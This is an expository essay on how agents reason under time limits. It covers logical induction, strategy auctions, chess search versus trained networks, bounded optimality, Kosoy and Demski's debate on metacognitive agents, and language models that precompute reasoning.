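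The bettor now has a reason for her 10%. Losing money to someone who knows the digit no longer puts her at fault, as it did under the old betting argument. Under the new one, she is at fault only if she could lose an unlimited amount of money to programs that also work within a time limit.

### No date on the guarantee

"Approaches" means that for any margin of error, there is some day after which the price stays within that margin. The theorems put no limit on when that day comes. A market could set absurd prices for its first million days and still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited gains in finite time.

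Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a date by which its price is sure to be close to $1. Such a program would let us decide whether any sentence is provable. We would search for a proof while watching for a day after the calculated date when the price was still too low. If the sentence is provable, we would eventually find a proof. Otherwise its price settles below $1, so we would eventually see such a day. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability for theories as strong as ordinary arithmetic.

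The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It cannot focus on the one sentence an agent needs, and it doesn't account for the resources that thinking uses, which was Savage's original concern. *ARCHES* adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task.

An agent with a minute left can still use the principle behind the market. It can treat its question as one of a series and go by how often similar statements have turned out to be true. This takes little computation if the agent has already kept a record of those results.

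### An auction between strategies

Oesterheld and colleagues apply a similar idea to choices instead of sentences. Their agent makes an endless series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. In one example, it can take either a certain 0.6 or the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit and then choose. Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory under which an agent that can't predict the digit should take the 0.6.

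The agent uses a set of programs called *hypotheses*. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent holds an auction in which the highest promise wins, though no hypothesis may bid more than it owns. The agent follows the winner's recommendation, and the winner pays what it promised and collects the actual reward. Each hypothesis also receives an allowance, which shrinks from round to round, but its total grows without limit.

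Suppose the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, with a new remote digit each time. A hypothesis that recommends taking the 0.6 and promises 0.6 always breaks even. Another recommends betting on the digit and promises 0.9. It collects 0.5 on average, so it loses about 0.4 each time the agent follows it. If this hypothesis receives an allowance of 1/n in round n, it gets about 14.4 over the first million rounds, enough to cover 36 such losses. The next nine million rounds add only 2.3, enough for about six more. The agent never stops testing the exaggerated promise, but tests it more and more rarely, and its average reward approaches 0.6.

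The general criterion requires that, in the long run, the agent not expect more on average than it gets. The agent must also keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall further and further short of its predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent does at least as well, on average in the long run, as any option whose guaranteed reward it can identify quickly. The agent also learns to value unpredictable digits at their average.

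This approach can handle decisions in which the reward depends on the agent's own reasoning. Suppose one option gives 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option and 0 if it wouldn't. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose and would do better by choosing the other, which is a contradiction. The auction avoids this because the agent gets 0 whenever it tries the second option, so it learns to take the 0.5.

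The guarantee again holds only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agent must eventually treat the binary digits of pi as a 50–50 bet, but needn't at the start. They also prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that satisfies the criterion for every hypothesis within a given time limit can't itself run within that limit, though it may need only slightly longer. An agent with one minute to decide must therefore choose among strategies that take less than a minute. They add that no theory could specify the best way to use, say, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem.

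An agent could, however, run the auction before its deadline, on practice puzzles whose answers it can check afterwards. When the real question came, it would follow whichever strategy was ahead. This resembles the suggestion in the 2019 exchange that an agent should practise on puzzles it has invented. But the theorems don't establish how many puzzles would be enough, and they cover only the series of decisions the agent has been facing, so a strategy that wins on puzzles might still fail at a rescue.

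## Chess against the clock

An agent can practice on as many chess puzzles as it wants, and in a timed game it has to solve each new one quickly. In the 2019 exchange, the researcher who defended logic used chess as an example. He argued that once an agent understands the rules, its progress should depend on how long it can think and not on how many games it has played against other people.

The rules of chess determine whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw for the player to move. A checkmated player has lost. A position is a win if the player can move to one that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to one that the opponent can win. The remaining positions are draws. A computer could in principle work backwards like this from the ends of games to the starting position, and computers have done it for all positions with seven pieces or fewer. But chess has roughly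 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so nobody has worked out the value of most of them.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, collected about 530 million positions from 10 million online games. Only 14.7% of the positions in a fresh sample of games were already in the collection, mostly from the opening moves. So after the opening, the position a player has to analyse usually appears only when the opponent's move starts the player's clock, which makes analysing it a just-in-time deduction.

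### One ply and two

A *ply* is one move by one player. Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a knight on d5 and pawns on a4, e6, f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and the queen can capture either the knight or the pawn on a4. With the usual values of 9 for a queen, 3 for a knight and 1 for a pawn, White is 4 points ahead.

| White's move | Lead after one ply | Lead after Black's best reply |
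|---|---|---|
| Queen takes knight | 7 | −2 |
| Queen takes pawn | 5 | 5 |

If a player looks one ply ahead, she takes the knight with her queen. If she looks two plies ahead, she sees that the pawn on e6 can then take the queen, so she takes the pawn on a4 instead. If she looked three plies ahead, she would also see that taking the a4 pawn threatens checkmate on e8.

*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane et al., 2025) gives a harder example. In a one-ply search, Black's best move is to capture a pawn with the queen. A deeper search shows that this moves the queen away from the black king, so White can sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. Black should offer to exchange queens instead.

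A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking two plies ahead means checking about 900 sequences. Looking ten plies ahead means checking about 590 trillion, which would take about a week at a billion a second. Stockfish, the leading chess program, looks much further ahead by skipping most sequences. It searches to one ply, then two, then three, and so on, so it has a move ready whenever its time runs out. Repeating the shallow searches takes little extra time. If each search took 30 times as long as the one before, the repeats would add only about 3% to the total.

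### How people spend their time

Russek and colleagues used chess to test whether people think longest when thinking is most useful. They took 12.49 million games that people had played on the website Lichess in 2019, with starting times from one minute to half an hour per player. For 519 million moves, they compared the move Stockfish chose after looking one ply ahead with its choice after looking about 15 plies ahead. The benefit of thinking is

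benefit = U(deep move) − U(quick move)

where U is the player's chance of winning according to the deep search. If both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero. If the quick move leaves a 50% chance of winning and the deep move a 70% chance, it is 0.2.

At every time limit, players spent longer on positions where the benefit was greater. When the benefit was 0.4 rather than zero, they took about 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games and about two-thirds of a second longer in one-minute games. The relationship was modestly stronger among better players.

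A player can't know the benefit of thinking before she has done it. The researchers therefore also calculated an expected benefit, which treats the value of each promising move as uncertain. Suppose two moves seem to offer a 50% and a 48% chance of winning, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Learning the true values would raise her chance of winning by about 4.7 percentage points on average. If the second move seemed to offer only 20%, the average gain would be less than a tenth of a point, because learning the true values would almost never change her choice. The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Even when the deep search confirmed the quick move, players had spent longer where the expected benefit was higher.

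This calculation still credits players with some knowledge they lack, because it takes the size of the uncertainty from the deep search. It also doesn't explain how people decide when to think. The researchers measured the value of time from how often players with different amounts of time left went on to win. By that measure, players sped up too little as their clocks ran down.

Good use of time explains only part of chess skill, since strong players also see a lot at a glance. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied tournaments of blitz chess, in which each game lasts five minutes. Players had less than 5% of the normal time, yet their blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in their overall ratings.

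Burns interprets this as evidence that fast processes such as recognition explain much of chess skill. But a correlation shows only that players rank similarly, and everyone might play much worse in blitz. Players who search well when they have time may also search well when they have little. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* offers more direct evidence from Garry Kasparov's games against about half a dozen grandmasters at once. The study describes his playing strength in these games as only slightly lower than in ordinary tournaments. The drop was about 100 rating points, enough to move him from first in the world to around tenth.

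### Turning slow search into fast judgement

Schut, Russek and colleagues report that people improve more when they think for longer during their games (*Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking*). Slow thinking in one game may therefore lead to better quick judgements in later ones. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, improves in a similar way without learning from human games.

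AlphaZero has a neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. At first its answers are random. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, concentrating on moves that the network favours or that have turned out well so far in the search.
2. It counts how often the search visited each move, and uses these counts to choose what to play.
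3. After the game, the training procedure adjusts the network so that its probabilities are closer to the visit counts and its estimates are closer to the actual result.
4. The program plays more games with the improved network, which makes its searches better and gives the network better examples to learn from.

In the position with the queen, an untrained network might give 60% to taking the knight, 30% to taking the pawn and 10% to everything else. The search soon finds that after the knight capture, Black can take the queen. After 400 tries, it might have visited the knight capture 20 times, the pawn capture 360 times and everything else 20 times. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards those shares, which are 5%, 90% and 5%. When a similar position comes up, the network favours the right capture straight away, and the search can use its time to look further ahead.

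The network is learning to predict the result of a search. These are the imagined games that the researcher in the 2019 exchange had in mind. He hoped an agent would start practicing this way on its own because of how it thinks, whereas AlphaZero's designers built the practice into its training.

To measure how well such a network plays on its own, Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. Each program played in three ways: choosing the network's most probable move, using the network to evaluate the position after each legal move, and running a full search of 400 tries per move.

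| Program | Most probable move | Evaluating each legal move | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

These are Elo ratings, in which a lead of d points corresponds to an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 100 points means scoring about 64%. By this formula, AlphaZero with a full search should score about 98% against its own network's first choices. But Leela's better network made up for most of the missing search. Using only an evaluation of each legal move, Leela came within 52 points of AlphaZero with a full search.

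### Trading training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this trade-off more carefully in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to connect opposite sides of the board. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards of different sizes. On a 9 × 9 board, he varied the amount of search from 1 to 512 positions per move.

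He found that with ten times as much training, a player could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. A player that needed to search 450 positions per move would need to search only 30 after ten times as much training, and 2 after a hundred times as much.

Jones was surprised that training, which takes so much computation, and search, which takes so little, could replace each other so simply. His explanation is that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, whereas training has to improve choices across all the positions that might come up.

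An agent with a deadline can train before the question arrives, but it can only search afterwards. Suppose a player has trained for 3 hours and needs 15 seconds of search per move. At Jones's rate, another 27 hours of training would reduce the search to 1 second. This would save time overall only after about 7,000 moves. But if the clock allows only one second per move, the extra training is useful from the first game.

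The exchange rate of ten to fifteen comes from one small game. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that playing strength also grows predictably with training in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

### Playing without search

Ruoss and colleagues tried an extreme form of this trade in chess. They had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second on each legal move in their positions. The resulting 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained a network to predict these evaluations. The network plays the legal move with the highest predicted evaluation, without looking at any replies.

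The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, even though almost none of the starting positions had appeared in its training. In the tournament it had a rating of 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish it had learned from, so it should score about 9% of the points in games between them. The network is a kind of compilation, but unlike Kautz and Selman's approximations, it can give wrong answers, because it produces a move for every position.

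The model also had trouble finishing games. When several moves were all almost certain to win, it rated them about equally and could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. Even a player whose individual moves all look good may need some way of following a plan over a long game.

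The network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess, and the researchers called this grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think this claim goes beyond the evidence. They point out that online ratings run higher than tournament ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow time limits needed to settle whether they play at grandmaster level.

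Networks have improved a lot since then, but the strongest programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026, on a rating list for games between computers. Both now combine search with a trained network, so fast judgement can make search more effective as well as replace it. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a better network design added more than 100 points to Leela's strength with search, and that Leela went on to beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

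Sometimes a fast judgement is better than a long search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break into. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated it as an easy win for itself, and it continued to evaluate the game as a win for over 100 moves. A network related to Leela's recognised a probable draw without any search, and assigned a probability of 92.8% to the only move that held it. Proving that a fortress holds can require a longer search than an engine can complete, but a network may recognise the fortress's general shape from earlier games.

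### Judging the whole program

If both search and trained judgement can fail, an agent needs some way of deciding how much to rely on each. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* proposes a standard called *bounded optimality*. Let M be a machine and E the environment in which it will work. For any program *l* that the machine can run, let V(*l*, M, E) be the expected value of the results, including the effects of any delay. A program *l*\* is bounded-optimal if

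V(*l*\*, M, E) ≥ V(*l*, M, E) for every program *l* that M can run.

The standard applies to the program as a whole and doesn't require each inference or move to be the best. Russell and Subramanian contrast it with the aim of eventually finding the right answer. A chess program can meet that aim and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

In this invented example, 70% of positions allow 2 seconds for a move and 30% allow 60 seconds. Scores run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

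| Program | With 2 seconds | With 60 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always search for 30 seconds | 0 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Always play at once | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Check the clock, then choose a method | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The third program loses a little because it has to spend time checking and choosing. It has the highest average, though it isn't the best program for either kind of position. The first program would be the best of the three if every position allowed 60 seconds, or if the machine were fast enough to finish a 60-second search in two seconds.

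This suits an agent that has to choose its strategy before it knows the question. The agent can compare how well different strategies do on average over the questions it expects, but it can't yet work out the value of each computation because it doesn't know what the computations will be about.

The agent may not know its deadline either. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* shows how to build programs that do well under any time limit if they run on a somewhat faster machine. Such a program can run a method for 1 second, then start again with 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, always keeping the last finished answer. If the deadline comes after the first second, the last finished run will have had more than a quarter of the total time. On a machine four times as fast, the agent would therefore do at least as well as if it had known the deadline from the start on the original machine, provided longer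 runs never give worse answers.

### Unfamiliar boards

A program that is bounded-optimal in one environment may do badly in another. Chess is unusually easy to prepare for, because a program can know the rules exactly and play against itself. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games, which would take a person about 15,000 years at eight one-hour games a day. Dudley can't practise rescues on this scale, and he has no exact rules for ropes and trains. If he imagined the rescues instead, any mistake in his understanding of how knots behave would become part of his training.

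In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network on Stockfish's choices and then tested it on artificial boards where the pieces moved as usual but White had 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights. On ordinary positions, the network chose the same move as Stockfish 56.3% of the time. On the artificial boards, it did so only 2% of the time, although 90.2% of its moves were legal, so it had learned how the pieces move much better than how to choose among legal moves.

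That comparison is somewhat harsh on the network, because a player with fifteen knights may have many good moves besides the one Stockfish ranks first. But whole games gave a similar result. Chess960 shuffles the back-row pieces at the start but keeps the same rules for winning. Compared with a deliberately weakened version of Stockfish, the network was about 115 rating points stronger at ordinary chess and about 124 points weaker at Chess960. Stockfish's search works from the rules, so it depends much less on having seen similar positions.

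Against opponents on Lichess, most of the loss disappeared, and the network's ratings in the two games were almost the same. The researchers suspect that human players also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so they also struggle when the pieces start in unusual places.

Practice on one kind of problem can also make an agent worse at the full task. Miłosz and colleagues took a strong network that plays without search and trained it further in several ways. The version trained only on puzzles improved the most at solving them of any version in the study, but lost about 260 rating points in full games. With that difference, it would score only about 18% against the original network. Chess puzzles have a winning move to find, while most positions in a game don't. An agent that practises on puzzles it invents could have the same problem, so it should also check its progress on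 complete tasks.

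## A slow program and a fast program with the same answers

Practice on invented problems is useful only if what the agent learns carries over to the world. In the 2019 exchange with fellow researcher Abram Demski, who defended logic, Vanessa Kosoy described a case where it clearly would. She doubted that a theory of agents needs logic, but her example is one of the clearest accounts of how an agent could prepare for a situation by reasoning beforehand.

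### A screen and two doors

The example uses two programs, P1 and P2, that always give the same output for the same input. P1 is shorter than P2 but slower. Hypothesis H1 describes the agent's surroundings using P1, and hypothesis H2 does so using P2. Both hypotheses are true, but H1 is easier to learn and harder to use than H2.

Kosoy gave no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Every morning a screen shows a code, and the agent has 5 seconds to open one of two doors. The reward is behind whichever door P1 outputs for that code, and the agent later sees where the reward was. P1 takes 60 seconds to run and P2 takes 1 second. P1 takes 20 bits to describe and P2 takes 200.

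There are about a million (2²⁰) descriptions of 20 bits. If each morning's result rules out half of the remaining candidates, the agent will find H1 after about 20 mornings. It still has to guess, because P1 gives its answer 55 seconds too late. H2 would give the answer in time, but with 2²⁰⁰ candidates the agent would need about 200 mornings to find it.

The agent has the rest of each day free. On the evening of day 20, it can make up 200 codes and run P1 on all of them, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Each output rules out half of the candidates for P2, just as a morning's result would. By the end of the run, the agent has learned M, the mathematical statement "H1 = H2". From H1 and M it deduces that the reward will be behind the door that P2 outputs, and from day 21 it can find the answer in one second.

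| What the agent learns | Mornings needed | Evening runs of P1 | Time to answer | Correct doors in 1,000 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 only | 20 | 0 | 60 seconds | 500 |
| H2 directly | 200 | 0 | 1 second | 900 |
| H1 and M | 20 | 200 | 1 second | 990 |

The last column assumes that the agent guesses until it has a usable answer, and that its guesses are right half the time. The agent couldn't get the same result by storing every answer. If the codes are 40 bits long, running P1 on all of them would take about two million years.

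These numbers are optimistic, because observations aren't always so informative. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's survey of her research programme, gives the example of an agent that must guess a password and gets no reward until it enters the whole password correctly. Each failure rules out only one candidate, so a 20-bit password takes about 524,000 attempts on average, although the password's description is no longer than P1's.

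The numbers also don't include the work of finding a program that fits the observations. Running a million candidates for 60 seconds each would take about two years, and no computer could try 2²⁰⁰ of them. The agent would need a quicker way to find P2. Chess programs do something similar. A short program can search from the rules, and self-play turns the results of slow searches into a long but fast network. But the network only approximates the search, so the corresponding version of M would be "these two usually agree".

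### Letting the agent choose what to run

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer fixes the set of hypotheses beforehand, and the agent must have enough time to evaluate all of them. With a deadline of 5 seconds, the designer would leave out H1 because P1 is too slow. The agent would then have to learn H2 from 200 mornings of experience.

Kosoy proposed an alternative called *Turing reinforcement learning*, after the universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. The learner can ask an attached computer of this kind to run any program for a limited time, and it observes the output just as it observes the doors. It knows from the start that computations give consistent answers, and perhaps a little about what programs mean, and it learns the rest by running them.

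Its hypotheses can also be incomplete. One might be that the doors follow P1, with no prediction about anything else in the building. The agent can therefore consider H1 without running P1 every morning, and it can learn when P1 is worth running. Spending a minute of computing time becomes a choice, like opening a door, that the agent judges by the reward that follows.

Kosoy then suggested what a theorem about such an agent should guarantee. Take any hypothesis H about the world and any purely mathematical hypothesis M. The agent should learn to act as well as H and M together allow, once it has had

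- enough physical samples for the complexity of H, and
- enough mathematical samples for the complexity of M.

Here, a physical sample is a morning at the doors, and a mathematical sample is a run of a program. The agent can learn the 200 bits of P2 in much less time if each sample takes a minute rather than a morning.

Mathematical samples are also safer. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two doors is fatal. It can't safely find out by trying them, and no learning method can guarantee a good result in both possible worlds. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls such irreversible mistakes traps. Running a program rarely does lasting harm, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations by trial and error. Dudley can't practice with the real train and Nell, but he can repeat a calculation about them as often as he likes.

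### What Kosoy and Demski disagreed about

Kosoy preferred to judge learning methods by what they achieve. She argued that we can only speculate about what goes on inside an intelligent agent, but we should be able to explain what makes it intelligent. Her usual measure was *regret*, the reward an agent misses compared with one that knew the truth from the start. In the example, an agent that knew H2 from the start would open 1,000 correct doors. The regret is therefore 100 for an agent that learns H2 directly and 10 for one that learns H1 and M.

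Demski had suggested that a standard like regret, which refers only to reward, leaves no clear role for prediction. Kosoy replied that the methods she used to prove bounds on regret do make predictions. They pick a hypothesis at random, with more probable ones more likely to be picked, and act as if it were true. This gave her a reason to value prediction, but she knew of no similar reason to value logic. She asked Demski to specify how an agent benefits from making up mathematical puzzles, and said she would be very interested if someone proved her wrong.

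Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, supports her view of prediction. He proves that an agent can't have low average regret across suitable tasks without something like a model of the world and a memory that works like a set of beliefs. So a standard based only on reward can require an agent to predict, even if its designers never ask for prediction. The proof doesn't show whether the agent also has to practise on puzzles.

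Demski answered that an agent can try out ways of reasoning on computations it can run. It then learns to judge computations it can't run, and some of those judgements help it in the world. Suppose it has watched many short programs that start from an odd number and keep adding 2. It may learn that they never reach an even number. It can then predict that a program of this kind that would run for a century will never print an even number.

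Demski also thought a theory of intelligence should explain things people plainly do, such as how mathematicians often form sensible opinions about unproved statements. Logical induction defines what it would mean to do this well, but it is much too slow to be how people do it, so he thought there was still something to understand. He thought a theory that explained this could be worth having even if it never lowered anyone's regret.

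Kosoy agreed that the idea of practice had merit and said that Turing reinforcement learning could express it. She still saw no need for *formal* logic, in which an agent proves theorems from axioms. For example, when two agents can read each other's source code before a game, some researchers have them prove theorems about each other's programs. Kosoy would instead repeatedly pair up learning agents from a large population to play games, so that they learn from experience how to reason about code.

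Some of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Demski said that progress at chess should depend on thinking time, and Kosoy objected that an agent first needs a series of experiences to learn the rules. Demski agreed, and explained that an agent may have enough experience to learn the rules but far too little to learn to play well. In terms of Kosoy's example, the agent has learned H1 and needs to find H2 by thinking.

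The example seems to answer Kosoy's question about puzzles, since 200 made-up codes reduce the agent's regret from 100 to 10. The agent also has to deduce which door to open by combining H1 with M. But this is a single easy step, and the agent learned M by running programs, without axioms or proofs. So the example is good evidence for reasoning in advance, but much weaker evidence for formal logic.

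### Testing a strategy or proving a bound

The reader who summarised the exchange asked whether agents would test their strategies on invented puzzles, since they might prove bounds on performance instead. In the example, the agent would want to know that its candidate for P2 always gives the same answer as P1 and finishes within 5 seconds.

Comparing the two programs on one code takes 61 seconds, so 300 comparisons take about five hours. If the candidate were wrong on more than 1% of codes, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests. The codes must be random, because a candidate could be right on every code in a predictable sample and wrong on many others. Even random tests would almost certainly miss an error that affects only one code in a trillion. Such an error hardly matters if the screen shows codes at random, but it could be disastrous if an opponent chooses them.

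A proof that the two programs agree would cover every code. On the Remote Agent, a model checker caught the kind of timing error that ground testing missed. But no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always agree. The agent could spend the evening looking for a proof and have none by morning, whereas 150 tests would have given it some evidence.

Proved time bounds also tend to describe the worst case, as D'Agostino and Floridi's limits do. An agent that relied only on proved bounds would reject a method that almost always met the deadline.

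A proof also depends on its assumptions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol won't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. Kosoy still wants proofs, because without a theory it is hard to know whether test results will hold in new conditions. The chess network's results, for example, did not hold on artificial boards, where it rarely matched Stockfish.

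*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested a language-model agent that explicitly decides which computations are worth doing. At the main budget settings, it did better than agents without this step in every matched comparison, across four benchmarks and three models. It also used more of its computing budget than they did, so better decisions may not explain all of the improvement.

*Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (2026) proves bounds and checks them with the proof-checking program Lean. In one of its models, an agent makes repeated attempts to replace a faulty program. After k attempts, the chance that its chosen program is still wrong is at most 2⁻ᵏ plus an error term. For ten attempts, 2⁻ᵏ is below 0.1%. An agent that never reconsiders its program has a regret of at least half the number of rounds. These guarantees are strong, but an agent can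 use them only if its situation fits the model.

An agent can also combine the two approaches, as *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains using the example of *automata*. An automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. Suppose a learner has to work out what an unknown automaton does. The learner can run the automaton on any input, or propose a complete description of it and receive a counterexample if the description is wrong.

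Say the automaton outputs "odd" or "even" according to how many 1s it has read. The learner tries 1 and gets "odd", then tries 0 and gets "even". It proposes that the last symbol decides the output. The counterexample is 11, which ends in 1 but gives "even", so the learner revises its description.

Computer scientists have proved that suitable methods always reach a correct description, and that the number of queries grows only as a fixed power of the number of states. If nobody is available to supply counterexamples, the learner can look for them by testing its description on random inputs, or use the description until it gives a wrong answer. Random testing can make the learner confident only that its description is nearly always right on inputs drawn the same way.

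In this approach, someone can complete a proof about the learning method long before the agent needs it. The agent then uses tests to learn about the particular machine in front of it. This seems better than choosing between tests and proofs. The reader thought that an agent would use logic either way, but Kosoy would probably disagree, since an agent can run tests without formal logic.

### Metacognitive agents

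Kosoy later changed the name from Turing reinforcement learning to *metacognitive agents* because "reinforcement learning" suggests a world without traps. She lists these agents in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* as one of the three main interests of her research group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory.

A metacognitive agent can believe that the world follows a certain program without knowing what that program will output. A question about the world then becomes a question about a computation, which the agent can work on in its free time. If the world does follow some program, the agent could in principle describe the world exactly and be unsure only about the results of computations.

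In one of Kosoy's sketches, the agent has three parts. A *simulator* runs programs. A *learner* selects which programs the simulator runs and uses the results to write a new program. A *controller* runs that new program when the agent has to act in real time. In the example with the doors, the learner would use the simulator to run P1 through the evening and would give P2 to the controller before morning.

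Kosoy also had to set a standard for how well such an agent should do. The agent's hypotheses are partly about the world and partly about programs, and there are two simple ways to derive a standard from them.

One standard leaves out everything the agent could find out about programs. Under this standard, P1 could output anything, so H1 doesn't help the agent with the doors. An agent that guessed every morning would meet the standard with 500 correct doors out of 1,000, so it would have no reason to spend its evenings running programs.

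The other is to assume that the agent knows every mathematical fact, which is called logical omniscience. H1 then determines the correct door for every code, so an agent that has learned H1 should never be wrong again, even though P1 takes a minute to run and the agent has 5 seconds. Kosoy says that this assumption leads to agents like AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which no computer could run.

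Kosoy's own standard lies in between. It compares the agent with one that already knows the true hypothesis, including what that hypothesis says about programs, but has to run programs to discover anything else. If the hypothesis is H1 alone, the agent may keep guessing, because P1 takes a minute to run and the agent has only 5 seconds. If the hypothesis also includes M, the agent should eventually choose the right door every morning. It falls short if it still hasn't learned M after plenty of free evenings.

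This standard differs from that of logical induction because it measures reward and the agent chooses which computations to run. Kosoy also wants the agent to use what it learns about programs to improve how it learns.

### What researchers have proved so far

The guarantee with separate physical and mathematical samples is still a goal. In 2019 Kosoy called Turing reinforcement learning "rather half-baked" and said she hadn't worked out the details. When describing her group's work, she also treats a formal account of how agents improve themselves as a future result, writing that the theory *would* lead to one.

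The main results so far concern incomplete hypotheses, which a metacognitive agent needs because no program can work out what every other program does, so the agent's theory of computations can never be complete. Kosoy and her colleague Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis can leave some facts open and the agent prepares for the worst case it allows. An early outside assessment, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, called the provable guarantees "pretty weak" but suggested that the theory might be a step towards better ones.

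The guarantees have improved since then. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for a very wide range of problems with incomplete hypotheses. Their method forms beliefs much as logical induction does, then uses them to choose actions. They think a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty will also need metacognition.

A bound on regret doesn't guarantee that the agent can do the necessary calculations in time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) addresses this for a simpler kind of problem. In each round the agent picks an option, sees the outcome and receives a reward. The true hypothesis limits what the outcome can be on average, and an adversary decides the rest. For example, the hypothesis might require an option's average reward to be between 0.6 and 0.9, and the adversary can choose any value in that range. The option is then worth 0.6,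 because the agent can't count on more.

If V\* is the value of the best option and T is the number of rounds, the regret is

R = T × V\* − the agent's expected total reward

Kosoy and Pathak describe a special case in which an agent can learn with a reasonable amount of computing, and its regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, regret would be 100 over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million, so the average regret per round would fall from 0.01 to 0.001.

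They require a definite rate of this kind because a weaker requirement would be too easy to meet. If regret per round only had to shrink eventually, a very slow learner could count as fast by putting off its hardest calculations until it had collected so much data that the calculations looked short by comparison. Putting them off wouldn't help an agent with a deadline.

Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small extensions of their special case are NP-hard, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Their result may therefore be close to the limit of what an agent can learn quickly. The result also doesn't cover practice in free time, because the agent in their model has no computer to run programs on. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports experiments in which infra-Bayesian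 learners do better than classical ones in the worst case.

Kosoy has also asked whether an agent could run out of interesting things to learn about computations. It could always memorise one more output, but that wouldn't teach it new structure. She conjectures that for every true hypothesis about computations there is a more precise one that the agent couldn't reach just by adding a finite number of observed outputs to the first. She considers this very probable but hasn't proved it.

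## Language models that reason before the question arrives

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers now train models to write out intermediate reasoning before answering. This helps a lot on hard problems but takes time, because each extra token adds about the same delay. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a delay of about 0.047 seconds per token on one commercial service. At that rate, 8,000 tokens of reasoning take a little over six minutes.

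Often the model has had most of what it needs for much longer than that. A coding assistant can read a program days before anyone asks it to fix a bug. It could reason about the program in the meantime, much as Kosoy's agent uses its free evenings to run programs.

### A competition problem in two parts

*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting maths problems in two. The model first gets the *context*, usually everything except the last sentence, and later gets the *question*. One problem comes from the AIME, a competition for American school students. In its context, Alice and Bob take turns to remove either 1 or 4 counters from a stack of n. Alice goes first, and whoever removes the last counter wins. The question is how many values of n up to 2024 let Bob force a win.

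A model can do nearly all the reasoning before it sees the question. A player who faces 1 counter takes it and wins, so a player who faces 2 loses, because she can only leave 1. Working upwards in this way shows that the player to move also loses at 5, 7, 10 and 12, and in general whenever n leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by 5. Alice moves first, so Bob wins on those stacks. When the question arrives, the model only has to count them. Up to 2024 there are 404 multiples of 5 and 405 numbers with remainder 2, so the answer is 809.

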